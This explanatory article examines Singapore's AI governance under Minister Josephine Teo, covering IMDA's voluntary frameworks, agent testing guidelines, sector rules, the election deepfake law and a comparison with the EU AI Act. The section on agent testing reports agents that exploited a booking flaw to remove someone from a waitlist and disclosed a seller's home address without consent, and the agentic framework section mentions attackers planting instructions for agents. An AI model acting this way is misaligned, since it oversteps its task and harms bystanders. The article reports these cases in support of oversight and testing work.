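# Josephine Teo on regulating AI: why Singapore has held back from a broad AI law

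## Who is Josephine Teo, and what does Singapore use in place of an AI law?

Josephine Teo is Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information. She has led the ministry since 15 May 2021, when it was called the Ministry of Communications and Information. It was given its present name, shortened to MDDI, in July 2024. She is also minister-in-charge of the Cyber Security Agency and of Smart Nation, the government's digitalisation programme. Teo studied economics, worked for ten years at the Economic Development Board, which courts foreign investors, and entered Parliament in 2006 for the governing People's Action Party. Her ministry oversees the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that writes Singapore's general guidance on AI. She shares responsibility for AI policy with others in government. The May 2026 revision of the National AI Strategy, for which Teo wrote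 the foreword, describes a National AI Council that was set up that February and is chaired by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The financial and health authorities also publish their own AI guidance.

As of December 2026, Singapore has no horizontal AI law, meaning a single law that applies to AI across all sectors, such as the European Union's AI Act. Companies there must still obey existing statutes, such as those on personal data, and a few laws that each target a specific harm, such as faked videos of election candidates. For AI in general, the government relies on voluntary frameworks, which are guidance with no penalty for organisations that ignore it. It has also built testing tools and a scheme for accrediting testers, and regulators have added guidance for sectors such as finance and healthcare.

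### The Model AI Governance Frameworks

IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, issued the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. The framework is for companies in any sector that use AI to make decisions or to help people make them. It advises them on who is responsible for an AI system, how much control a human keeps over decisions, how to manage data and models, and what to tell customers. To set the level of human control, a company estimates the probability and severity of harm, then decides whether a person should approve each decision, supervise and step in when needed, or stay out of it. For example, a shop's product recommendations can run unattended, while a system that helps diagnose patients needs a doctor's approval.

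The second framework, from May 2024, covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. IMDA published it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary that also looks after its testing tools. It is meant for a wider readership than the first, because a bank's chatbot may involve a model developer, a cloud provider and an application builder as well as the bank. Much of the advice is about dividing responsibility among these parties. Its nine headings include training data, incident reporting, security and ways of marking AI-made content. It also suggests that developers disclose basic safety information about their models in a standard form, like a food label.

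The newest framework concerns AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions with little human direction. Teo announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it was the world's first comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly. A revised version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 20 May, with changes that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

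IMDA advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before switching it on. They should first judge how much damage a mistake would do, which depends on whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. A meeting booked at the wrong time can be rebooked, but an email sent to an outsider can't be taken back. Organisations should then judge how likely a mistake is. Mistakes are more likely when the agent has more freedom to choose its own steps, when the task is more complex, and when the agent is more exposed to outside systems, where an attacker can plant instructions for it to pick up. Some tasks will turn out to be unsuitable for an agent. For the rest, organisations should limit the tools and data the agent can use.

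Dayos, an automation company with headquarters in Singapore, gave IMDA a worked example. It scored every type of internal IT request by how severe an error could be, whether the action was reversible, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, mostly password resets and similar tasks, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments.

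Once an agent is in use, IMDA wants organisations to define the points at which it must stop and wait for a human. Four kinds of situation can call for approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, taking a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a communication or making a payment;
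- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- cases that users have reserved for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA describes healthcare and law as "high-risk domains". It uses the term as a general description, not as a legal category like high-risk AI in the EU.

Requiring human approval does little good if the reviewer has stopped paying attention. IMDA spends several pages on this problem, known as automation bias, in which people come to trust a system that has usually been right. It says that requests for approval should be short and make the risk plain, and that organisations can require reviewers to give a written reason for the riskiest actions. Organisations should also track how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change an agent's proposals, since a very low rejection rate may mean they are approving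 without checking. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA also recommends automated monitoring alongside the human checks, because continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

Responsibility must also be clear. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set the minimum safeguards, and the employees who use them report faults. If a vendor supplies the agent, the contract should state who is responsible for security and data protection. If the vendor reveals too little about how the agent works, the customer should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

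IMDA favours hard limits over written instructions, especially for riskier actions. Blocking a tool is safer than telling an agent not to use it, because the agent may fail to retain the instruction or be manipulated into ignoring it. Before launch, IMDA recommends that organisations test whether the agent completes whole tasks correctly, follows company policy and uses its tools properly. They should then release it gradually and keep monitoring it. Users need to know what the agent can do, which data it can see and what they remain responsible for. IMDA also recommends training, partly so that employees keep the skills needed for work the agent now does.

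None of the three frameworks is binding. A company that lets an agent make payments without human approval goes against IMDA's advice but faces no penalty for doing so. If the same agent leaks customers' personal data, the company can still be liable under data protection law, as it would be with any other software.

### Testing tools and accredited testers

The frameworks rely heavily on AI assurance, which means testing and checking an AI system, often through an outside firm, to show that it behaves as claimed. IMDA launched its first tool for this, AI Verify, in May 2022 and made it open-source in 2023. A company runs the software on its own system. Technical tests measure, for instance, whether a model makes more errors for one group of people than for another, and the company documents how it manages the system through process checks. The tool compares the results with 11 governance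 principles and produces a report. AI Verify has no official pass mark, and the report does not certify that the system is safe.

AI Verify at first covered conventional models, such as those that classify images or score loan applications. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, is for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It combines benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or false answers. IMDA has also written a starter kit for testing applications built on such models. These applications need their own tests because a model that does well on general benchmarks may still give wrong answers when it draws on a hospital's or airline's own documents.

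The Global AI Assurance Sandbox connects companies that deploy AI with specialist firms that try out testing methods on real applications. By May 2026 it had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors. Taking part is voluntary, as is using AI Verify and Moonshot. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a research body at Nanyang Technological University, studies how to test and secure advanced models and works with similar institutes abroad. It does not license AI products, and companies do not need its approval before a launch.

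When Teo announced the agentic framework in January, MDDI said that IMDA was preparing guidelines for testing agents. IMDA released them on 14 October 2026. The guide has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026): identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers should examine everything an agent did during a task as well as the final result. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave examples. One agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another, handling an online sale, gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. In both cases, a tester who checked only whether the agent had finished its job could have missed the harm.

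On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation launched an accreditation programme for testing firms. The programme evaluates applicants on technical, operational and financial grounds, and accreditation lasts one year. Five firms were the first to gain accreditation: PwC Singapore, Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering. Each is recognised for particular kinds of testing, so a business still has to check that a firm is competent to test its system, Ng said, according to AsiaOne. The programme accredits the testers, not the AI systems they test. It is meant to help businesses find a qualified tester, but does not require them to hire one.

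### Finance

Banks and insurers face firmer expectations from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, which is outside Teo's ministry. MAS published its first principles for AI in 2018, on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and opened a consultation on more detailed guidelines in November 2025. MAS issued the final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

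Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks from a system's design to its retirement, control the risks of AI that comes from other companies, and do all this in proportion to the risk. The board and senior management are responsible for oversight, and according to Tan they should decide how much AI risk the institution is willing to take. An institution is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

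Under the consultation draft, an institution would keep an inventory of all its uses of AI and rate the risk of each, according to *From principles to practice*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The rating would depend on the consequences of a failure, the complexity of the technology, and how much the institution relies on the system without human oversight. Uses with higher ratings would need more testing and closer supervision. An institution that had not built AI into its business processes would need only basic policies. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook to help institutions with the practical work. It was produced by a consortium of 24 members that included banks, insurers and capital market firms.

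Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to prepare for the parts of the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 for those on life cycle controls and on staff and technical capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on them would be useful.

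MAS cannot prosecute or fine a bank just for ignoring the AI guidelines. MAS guidelines have no statutory force, according to *Consequences of regulatory breach*, part of the law firm Baker McKenzie's guidance on cloud outsourcing in finance. But how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its overall risk, and MAS may require it to correct deficiencies. In outsourcing, MAS may also make an institution change its arrangements or take a service back in-house. MAS notices, by contrast, are binding, and breaching one is a criminal offence. Baker McKenzie was writing about the guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk, but the AI guidelines are the same type of instrument, so a bank should expect similar treatment. Hogan Lovells also calls the AI guidance non-binding and expects MAS to look at AI governance more often in its routine inspections. The guidelines therefore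 put more pressure on a bank that depends on its regulator's good opinion than a voluntary framework would.

### Healthcare

The Ministry of Health, the Health Sciences Authority and the public health system's technology agency, now called Synapxe, first published their Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines in October 2021. The guidelines advise developers on designing, building and testing medical AI, and they advise the hospitals and clinics that adopt it on using it, monitoring it and reviewing its performance. Both groups should be able to explain to doctors and patients what part AI plays in a person's care.

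These guidelines are good practice, and a developer can disregard them without breaking the law. But some of the products they cover are also subject to binding law. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and the Health Sciences Authority regulates medical devices under the Health Products Act, whether or not they contain AI. If a device requires registration, its developer cannot sell it in Singapore without the Authority's approval.

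## Why has Teo argued against an early, broad AI law?

Teo objects to passing one law for all AI before the government knows what that law should require, but she does not oppose AI legislation itself. She described the general idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 25 May 2022, when she launched the AI Verify testing tool. Singapore had no model to copy for regulating the digital world, according to EDB's *Collaborative, incremental approach is Singapore's way to regulate digital domain* (2022), a Straits Times report that the Economic Development Board republished. It would therefore work with technology companies on rules it could enforce. Teo compared laws to building blocks that a government puts in place as they become available. She did not expect digital rules to arrive in "one big bang" and stay good for decades. She pointed out that, three years after the Cybersecurity Act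 took effect, the government was already planning to revise it.

She applied this thinking to AI on 31 May 2024, in her *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She said Singapore had no overarching AI law and no immediate plans for one. It relied on three sets of tools: laws and regulations, research into risks and how to reduce them, and practical guidance such as the frameworks and testing software.

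### Existing laws

Teo's main argument in that speech was that Singapore was "not starting at ground zero", because existing law already covers many of the harms AI causes. If a false story spreads online, the government can order a correction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), whether a person or a machine wrote the story. Employers are accountable for biased hiring even if software chose the candidates. Where existing law has a gap, amending it may be more efficient than writing a new law. For example, Parliament had amended the Penal Code to make "sextortion", or threatening to distribute someone's intimate images, an offence, even if the images are deepfakes.

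This argument is strongest when AI is a new way of doing something already illegal. Her hiring example was weaker than it sounded because the workplace fairness law she mentioned was still to come in May 2024, although employers had guidelines on fair employment. MDDI (2026) still called the law "upcoming" in July 2026.

Teo also conceded that dealing with harm after it happens is easier than preventing it through better design. She compared AI to the early days of the car, when nobody understood all the risks or knew which safety measures would reduce them. She argued that research had to come first so that new laws would rest on evidence. The comparison is reasonable but uncomfortable, since people kept dying on the roads while that evidence built up.

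### Knowing where new rules are needed

On 6 November 2024 a Financial Times editor asked Teo whether Singapore needed new laws for problems such as deepfakes and fake news. "Yes and no", she replied, in an interview that her ministry released as *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit* (2024). She said laws against discrimination and misinformation should be "technology agnostic", but some uses of AI would need extra rules. The government could not know at the outset which ones, so it would watch closely and respond quickly. It was also learning by using AI itself, and more than 65,000 public officers had a secure version of generative AI. Teo said policymakers needed experience with AI to judge which safeguards were useful.

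Teo does want countries to agree on common rules. At the Reuters NEXT conference on 9 July 2024, she said the future looked "messy" without an international framework for AI (Kok, 2024, *Singapore minister says future without international AI framework 'messy'*). In November she said that global discussions can be slow, so Singapore has to act when it can.

Uncertainty about future harms is a good reason not to write a long list of banned uses, but a weaker reason to avoid general duties, such as assessing a system's risks or reporting serious incidents, because a government can impose those without predicting each harm. Waiting also works only if the government notices a problem in time. Singapore could learn about election deepfakes from countries that had faced them first, but it may not get the same warning about the next problem.

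### Tests and trials

Teo has also argued that the methods for checking AI are too immature to support strict requirements. At a Fortune conference on 22 July 2025, she said that there were no global interoperable standards and that nobody knew when there would be (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, 2025). She favoured taking small steps, then acting quickly once the government was ready.

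She went further in her *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (20 February 2026). She said that poorly targeted requirements could slow innovation and could also be a "false promise" to citizens, who would believe the government had protected them when it had not. This is her best argument for waiting. If the law requires a chatbot to pass a test that misses its most dangerous failures, the pass gives people a reason to trust a product they should be wary of.

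But Teo still sees value in imperfect tests. In the same discussion, she said it was more pragmatic to use the available tools, admit their shortcomings and keep improving them. She gave the example of an IKEA sofa, which buyers rely on the company to have tested. Users of AI cannot impose safety conditions themselves, she said, so policymakers had to decide where requirements should be mandatory and where industry could organise its own.

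The immaturity of testing is mainly an argument against requiring AI systems to pass tests. It matters little for mandatory disclosure, since a company can tell customers what data it keeps without a mature benchmark. The argument also weakens somewhat as testing improves, for instance through the October 2026 guidelines for agents.

Her remaining reason is that voluntary use shows which rules are practical. In Davos, Teo said that officials who regulate a technology without understanding how it works put themselves "in a very difficult position", and that they needed to keep talking with companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who was on the same panel, approved. He said that trying out an early product and collecting feedback would make it easier to agree on standards, EDB reported. Her ministry has since described guidelines for particular sectors as a source of feedback for later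 policy.

A voluntary trial can show that a requirement is unclear or too expensive, but the government learns much less from it about companies that don't take part. Firms that volunteer for testing are likely to be more careful, or to have more staff for the work, than firms that don't. Their experience can help officials write a better rule, but it can't show whether other firms will behave well without one.

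### The election deepfake law

At Reuters NEXT in July 2024, Teo said some existing laws "may not be specific enough" for AI-generated content, referring to deepfakes in elections. Chia (2024), in *Temporary deepfake ban discussed as way to tackle AI falsehoods*, reported that she had looked at South Korea, which banned AI-generated political content for 90 days before its election. Singapore could not copy that, because nobody there knows 90 days ahead when an election will be.

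Parliament passed a narrower law that October, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, known as ELIONA. In her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024), Teo explained that it prohibits publishing content that meets all four of these conditions:

- it is or includes online election advertising, which means material that seems intended to help or harm a candidate or party;
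- someone has generated or manipulated it digitally;
- it shows a candidate saying or doing something that he or she did not say or do;
- it is realistic enough for some members of the public to reasonably believe it.

The ban applies from when the election is formally called until polling closes. It covers fakes that flatter a candidate as well as those that damage one. Cartoons, beauty filters and obviously unrealistic memes remain legal. The ban does not cover private messages or reports by authorised news agencies, and people who share a fake have a defence if they had no reason to suspect it was fake.

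Candidates who want a fake removed must declare to the Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, that it misrepresents them. Officials also examine the content with detection tools. If the complaint is genuine, the Returning Officer can order people and platforms to take the content down or block access to it in Singapore. Teo (2024) said in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* that she expected them to respond within hours. A social media service that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. An individual faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can lose their seat.

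The older laws were not enough to deal with these fakes. The Returning Officer could already act against prohibited election advertising, but the fakes were not a prohibited category. POFMA did apply to them, and let the authorities order corrections or removal when a false statement of fact harmed the public interest. However, it usually leaves the false content online beside a correction, and Marketing-Interactive noted that a falsehood can spread faster than its rebuttal. ELIONA made the fakes themselves unlawful and gave candidates a direct way to complain about them.

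Teo deliberately kept the law narrow. She told Parliament that the government had considered a temporary ban on all political deepfakes, but saw nothing wrong with using AI to improve the background of a campaign picture. She declined MPs' requests to cover fake endorsements by celebrities because she saw no workable way to decide how influential a person had to be to be covered. She also would not exempt labelled fakes, since viewers can miss a label and anyone reposting the content can remove it.

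The resulting law is targeted, but it covers more than AI. It applies equally to a video that someone has spliced by hand. It also suited Teo's approach unusually well. Other countries had already shown the danger, Parliament could define the forbidden act, and the candidate could readily say whether the video was true, which is an advantage few other harms from AI offer.

Because the ban is narrow, a fake that appears a week before the election is called falls outside it, even if voters remember it. For those cases Teo relied on POFMA and other existing laws, and promised a code of practice for social media companies in 2025. Analysts thought the law timely but said its effect would depend on enforcement and public awareness, according to *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges* (Chin, 2024).

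### The online safety law

A year later Teo took a much wider law through Parliament. MPs passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill on 5 November 2025, according to Asia News Network's *Singapore Parliament passes online harms Bill after more than eight hours* (2025). The law covers 13 kinds of online harm, including harassment and the abuse of intimate images, whether or not they involve AI.

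Teo said in her *Second Reading Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo* (2025) that earlier laws had helped but had not solved the problem of online harm. Platforms took about five days or more to act on valid complaints and ignored many of them. Victims found the courts complex and expensive, and often could not tell who had attacked them. The new law therefore provides for an Online Safety Commission, due by June 2026, to support a commissioner who can order individuals, group administrators and platforms to deal with harmful content. The law also gives victims new grounds to sue and a way to find out who harmed them.

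Teo has presented this law as part of Singapore's answer to AI-generated abuse. She said in February 2026 that platforms had always told the government they were not responsible for creating such images. The new law requires them to remove an image once someone notifies them of it. That helps the victim, but the duty she described begins only after the image exists. It does not require developers of image generators to stop their tools from producing such images.

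### From "nutrition labels" to chatbot cards

Teo has preferred to start with voluntary guidance on AI products and decide about regulation later. In July 2024, for example, she announced plans for guidelines on generative AI. She said in her *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week* that developers should disclose their products' risks and limitations, much as a box of medicine contains a leaflet about side effects. The guidelines would also list what to test before release, and she compared this to the label on a household appliance. The aim was a common baseline for the industry, according to *Singapore to strengthen AI governance for a more business-supportive ecosystem* (Zhu, 2024).

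By May 2026 the government was discussing with technology companies "nutrition labels" that would tell consumers the right and wrong ways to use an app with AI features. Teo told Reuters on 20 May, "We may start with a voluntary framework", in an interview published by Free Malaysia Today as *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’*. The government would then assess how well the labels worked before deciding on the next step.

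The voluntary stage began on 20 July, when IMDA released its guidelines, according to MLex's *Singapore issues transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). They cover chatbots that the public or customers use, not all consumer apps with AI features. Teo said at the launch that the information users need is often "scattered", according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026). The proposed remedy is a single "info card" for each chatbot.

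According to IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, the card should answer four questions: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. IMDA strongly encourages companies to give at least one concrete answer to each, such as a warning to check the chatbot's facts before an important decision. A bare statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count. Users should see a short safety statement and a link to the card when they first open the chatbot. To illustrate the risks, IMDA mentions a person who ended up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide.

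The comparison with medicine slightly overstates what the info card does. Regulators generally require medicines to carry labels and check the information on them, but the info card is voluntary. IMDA also says that universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary widely between applications. A company could therefore publish an accurate card for a chatbot with poor safeguards. The public could at least hold the company to its promises, which is difficult when they are spread across several policies and blog posts.

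In May 2026 the MP Cassandra Lee asked whether age checks and default safety settings would become mandatory alongside the labels, and MDDI (2026) said it was still exploring this. In September she asked about mandatory disclosure for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving children or healthcare. MDDI (2026) replied that it would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harm might follow and whether existing measures work. It gave no date for a review and no measure of success. This is a weakness in Teo's step-by-step method, because a voluntary stage can continue indefinitely without either one.

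### Objections to voluntary rules

Voluntary codes apply only to companies that choose to follow them, and several MPs have asked the government when it will go further. In October 2025, Low Wu Yang Andre asked for its specific plan to regulate AI agents, and whether that plan would include new legal powers over agents' actions and AI-generated content. In a written reply, MDDI (2025) pointed to existing laws, sectoral guidance and targeted laws such as ELIONA. It said that many of the risks from agents were extensions of familiar ones, and that the government was running trials while it reviewed how to strengthen its frameworks. The reply did not commit the government to new legislation on agents.

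Cai Yinzhou raised a more urgent case in February 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after people used it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Cai asked whether IMDA would make content filters and digital watermarks mandatory for high-risk AI tools, and how the ministry would audit models for compliance with its framework. MDDI (2026) replied in writing that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and that it would update its policies as they matured. Teo had questioned five days earlier whether watermarking was the right approach, so her doubts about the technology seem genuine, but they don't explain why the reply didn't describe any audits.

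Singapore had some binding rules it could use in the Grok case. X is subject to the Codes of Practice for Online Safety, which require it to limit users' exposure to harmful content and report on its measures every year. MDDI (2026) said that IMDA was in talks with X, and that the company had stopped the Grok account from producing images of women and children in revealing clothing. But the codes apply to X because it is a designated social media service. They may not apply in the same way to a company that offers an image generator on its own website.

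The policy researcher Manoj Harjani doubts that existing laws and voluntary guidelines are sufficient for the riskiest uses of AI. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2025, he argues that governments have paid too little attention to people who deliberately attack or manipulate AI systems. Someone might, for example, fool a self-driving car or a door that opens by face recognition. This is a problem for Teo's first argument, because the attacker would probably be breaking an existing law, but that law would not make the car any safer.

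Another objection is that a voluntary code gives an injured person no remedy. In May 2026, Cai asked who pays if a large language model, being unpredictable, causes serious harm even after a company has taken reasonable precautions. MDDI (2026) replied that courts can apply existing tort and contract law, but it agreed to study whether there were gaps in accountability. The concession matters because a negligence claim normally fails if the company took reasonable care. Strict liability, which Cai also raised, would make the company pay anyway. The online safety law gives some victims new grounds to sue, but only for the harms it lists.

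Finally, some critics think the light-touch approach mainly serves industry. In *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law calls it a "political and economic settlement". On this view, Singapore reassures investors and makes it easier for capital and technology to flow in, while leaving private companies to build the infrastructure. The director suggests that Singapore may need firmer rules for particular sectors as AI use grows.

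Teo argues that safety and innovation are compatible. In her view, good governance allows innovation to continue, because people who have seen a technology cause harm become reluctant to use it. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* makes a similar argument, that companies can achieve some of what a broad law would by demonstrating that they can be trusted. That is plausible when the customer is a bank that can demand test results before it signs a contract, but less so for someone using a free chatbot, who has no such bargaining power.

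Singapore has a commercial interest in welcoming AI companies. On the day of Teo's interview about labels, it announced that OpenAI would open a laboratory there with an investment of more than US$234 million. The announcement doesn't prove that investors shaped the policy, and Teo has been willing to impose duties on large technology companies, with fines of up to S$1 million under the election law. But those duties mostly concern what platforms publish, and the companies that build and sell AI have had much more freedom to choose their safeguards.

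## How does Singapore's approach differ from the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies across industries and sorts uses of AI by risk. Companies must meet its requirements before they sell or use the riskier systems. For a company building such a system in Singapore, the AI frameworks are usually voluntary, and binding law mostly matters after something has gone wrong.

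### What the Act requires

The Act bans a short list of uses. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated situations. Another is software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended for either purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator that could foreseeably be misused in this way, unless it has built in reasonable safeguards.

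The EU's legal category of high-risk AI covers AI used for safety in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses. These uses include hiring, credit scoring, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The developer, or "provider", must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system, or "deployer", has fewer duties.

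Some transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. Businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must document each model, help companies that build on it understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

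National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many applications built by the developer of the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office's officials can enter business premises and order a company to explain its system.

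The maximum fine for a banned use of AI is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal reference page. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. For large companies, the maximum is whichever figure is higher.

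### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The EU is phasing in these duties. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which leaves the following start dates:

- 2 February 2025 for the original bans;
- 2 August 2025 for the duties on general-purpose models;
- 2 August 2026 for the transparency duties, although generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output;
- 2 December 2026 for the new bans on sexual images;
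- 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so companies gained 16 months. The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and softened a duty to train staff in AI, but it kept the main requirements for high-risk systems.

### Five differences

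| | EU AI Act | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| When duties arise | Mostly before a company sells or uses a system, and they continue afterwards | Mostly after harm occurs, except in fields such as medical devices |
| Who decides what is risky | Lawmakers, through lists of banned and high-risk uses | Usually the company, with guidance from IMDA or a sector regulator |
| What is compulsory | Duties on high-risk systems, chatbots, AI-made content and general-purpose models | General laws and a few targeted laws, but not the AI frameworks |
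| Who checks | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system, with authorities able to inspect | The company or a tester it hires, with regulators able to investigate breaches of existing law |
| What an injured person can do | Complain to an authority, ask for an explanation of some decisions, and sue under other laws | Complain or sue under existing laws, if one covers the harm |

Singapore and the EU differ less in how they check AI systems than it first appears. The EU lets providers assess their own products for most of the listed high-risk uses, and biometric systems are the only listed use that may require assessment by an outside body. A provider can also decide that a listed system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk rules, though it must document its reasoning and register the system.

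The EU AI Act requires the provider to carry out the self-assessment and keep the evidence, and an authority can demand to see that evidence and impose a fine. Singapore's AI Verify test is voluntary, and a company that skips it has no results to hand over.

### An employer screens job applicants

Suppose a company with 200 employees buys software that scores job applications and sends the 20 with the highest scores to a recruiter. The developer trained the software on past hiring decisions, and it has learned to give lower scores to people with career gaps, many of whom are women who stopped work to care for children.

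In the EU, the developer's duties would begin before it sold the software. It would have to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and correct them. The Omnibus lets it use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, for this purpose under strict conditions. The developer would then have to put the software through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of compliance, add the CE mark and register the software, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. If the software still discriminated, the authorities could act against the developer, which would help applicants to every company that had bought it.

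The European Commission's *Article 26* would also require the employer to follow the developer's instructions, appoint a competent person with the authority to oversee the software, and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer would have to tell applicants that it was using the software. If it had reason to think the software posed a risk to their rights, it would have to stop using it and alert the developer and the authorities.

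A rejected applicant could ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision, and could complain to the authorities. The AI Act would not give her compensation, so she would have to seek it under another law, such as national equality law. In the EU, equality law also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason.

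The EU rules have a large gap for older products. If a developer puts software on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to it unless the developer later makes significant changes to its design. The developer can keep selling the same version to new customers. Frequent updates may eventually bring many products under the rules, but applicants could still be assessed by an old, biased system for years.

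Singapore's main protection in this case would be the Workplace Fairness Act, which is not yet in force. Parliament passed its first part in January 2025 and the second, on resolving disputes, that November. The Ministry of Manpower aims to bring the Act into force at the end of 2027, according to its *Workplace Fairness (Dispute Resolution) Bill press release*, and DLA Piper's *Preparing for the Workplace Fairness Act* gave the same timing in February 2026. Employers with fewer than 25 employees will be exempt at first. The government will review that exemption five years after the law starts, according to BritCham Singapore's *Parliament passes second Workplace Fairness Bill, paving way for roll-out in end-2027*.

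The 200-person company is large enough to be covered by the Singapore Government Gazette's *Workplace Fairness Act 2025* (2025). It may not reject an applicant "on the ground of" any of 11 protected characteristics, including age, sex, race, disability and caregiving responsibilities, unless an exception applies, such as a genuine requirement of the job. A rejection can break this rule even if the characteristic was only one of the reasons for it, and the applicant does not have to show that the company treated someone else better.

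If the company set the software to reject women, the law should apply. This fits Teo's statement at the Financial Times conference in November 2024 that if an algorithm causes discrimination in recruitment, "the law should be able to accommodate it". The career gap is a harder case because the Act has no separate clause on indirect discrimination. The company could argue that it rejected the applicant for the gap, not for her sex or her caregiving. A court might reject that argument, but no court can rule on it until the law is in force.

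In The Straits Times' *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (2024), Yeong Zee Kin, chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, said that relying on existing law assumes AI is "merely a tool". That assumption works well when an employer uses software to act on its own prejudice, but less well when the software picks up a pattern that neither the employer nor the developer knew about.

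The applicant may also never learn that software scored her application, because the Workplace Fairness Act does not require the employer to tell her or to explain the score. If she suspects discrimination, she has a clearer route to compensation than the AI Act offers. The Singapore law creates a new right to sue over a discriminatory employment decision, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Workplace Fairness Act second bill passed* (2025). She must try mediation first. If that fails, a tribunal can hear claims of up to S$250,000 and the High Court can hear larger ones, according to Mondaq. The state can also act against the employer. For a repeated act of discrimination, a court can order a company to pay up to S$50,000 the first time and S$250,000 after that. But these duties fall on employers, so a developer that sells the same biased software to 50 companies has no duty under this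 law to fix it.

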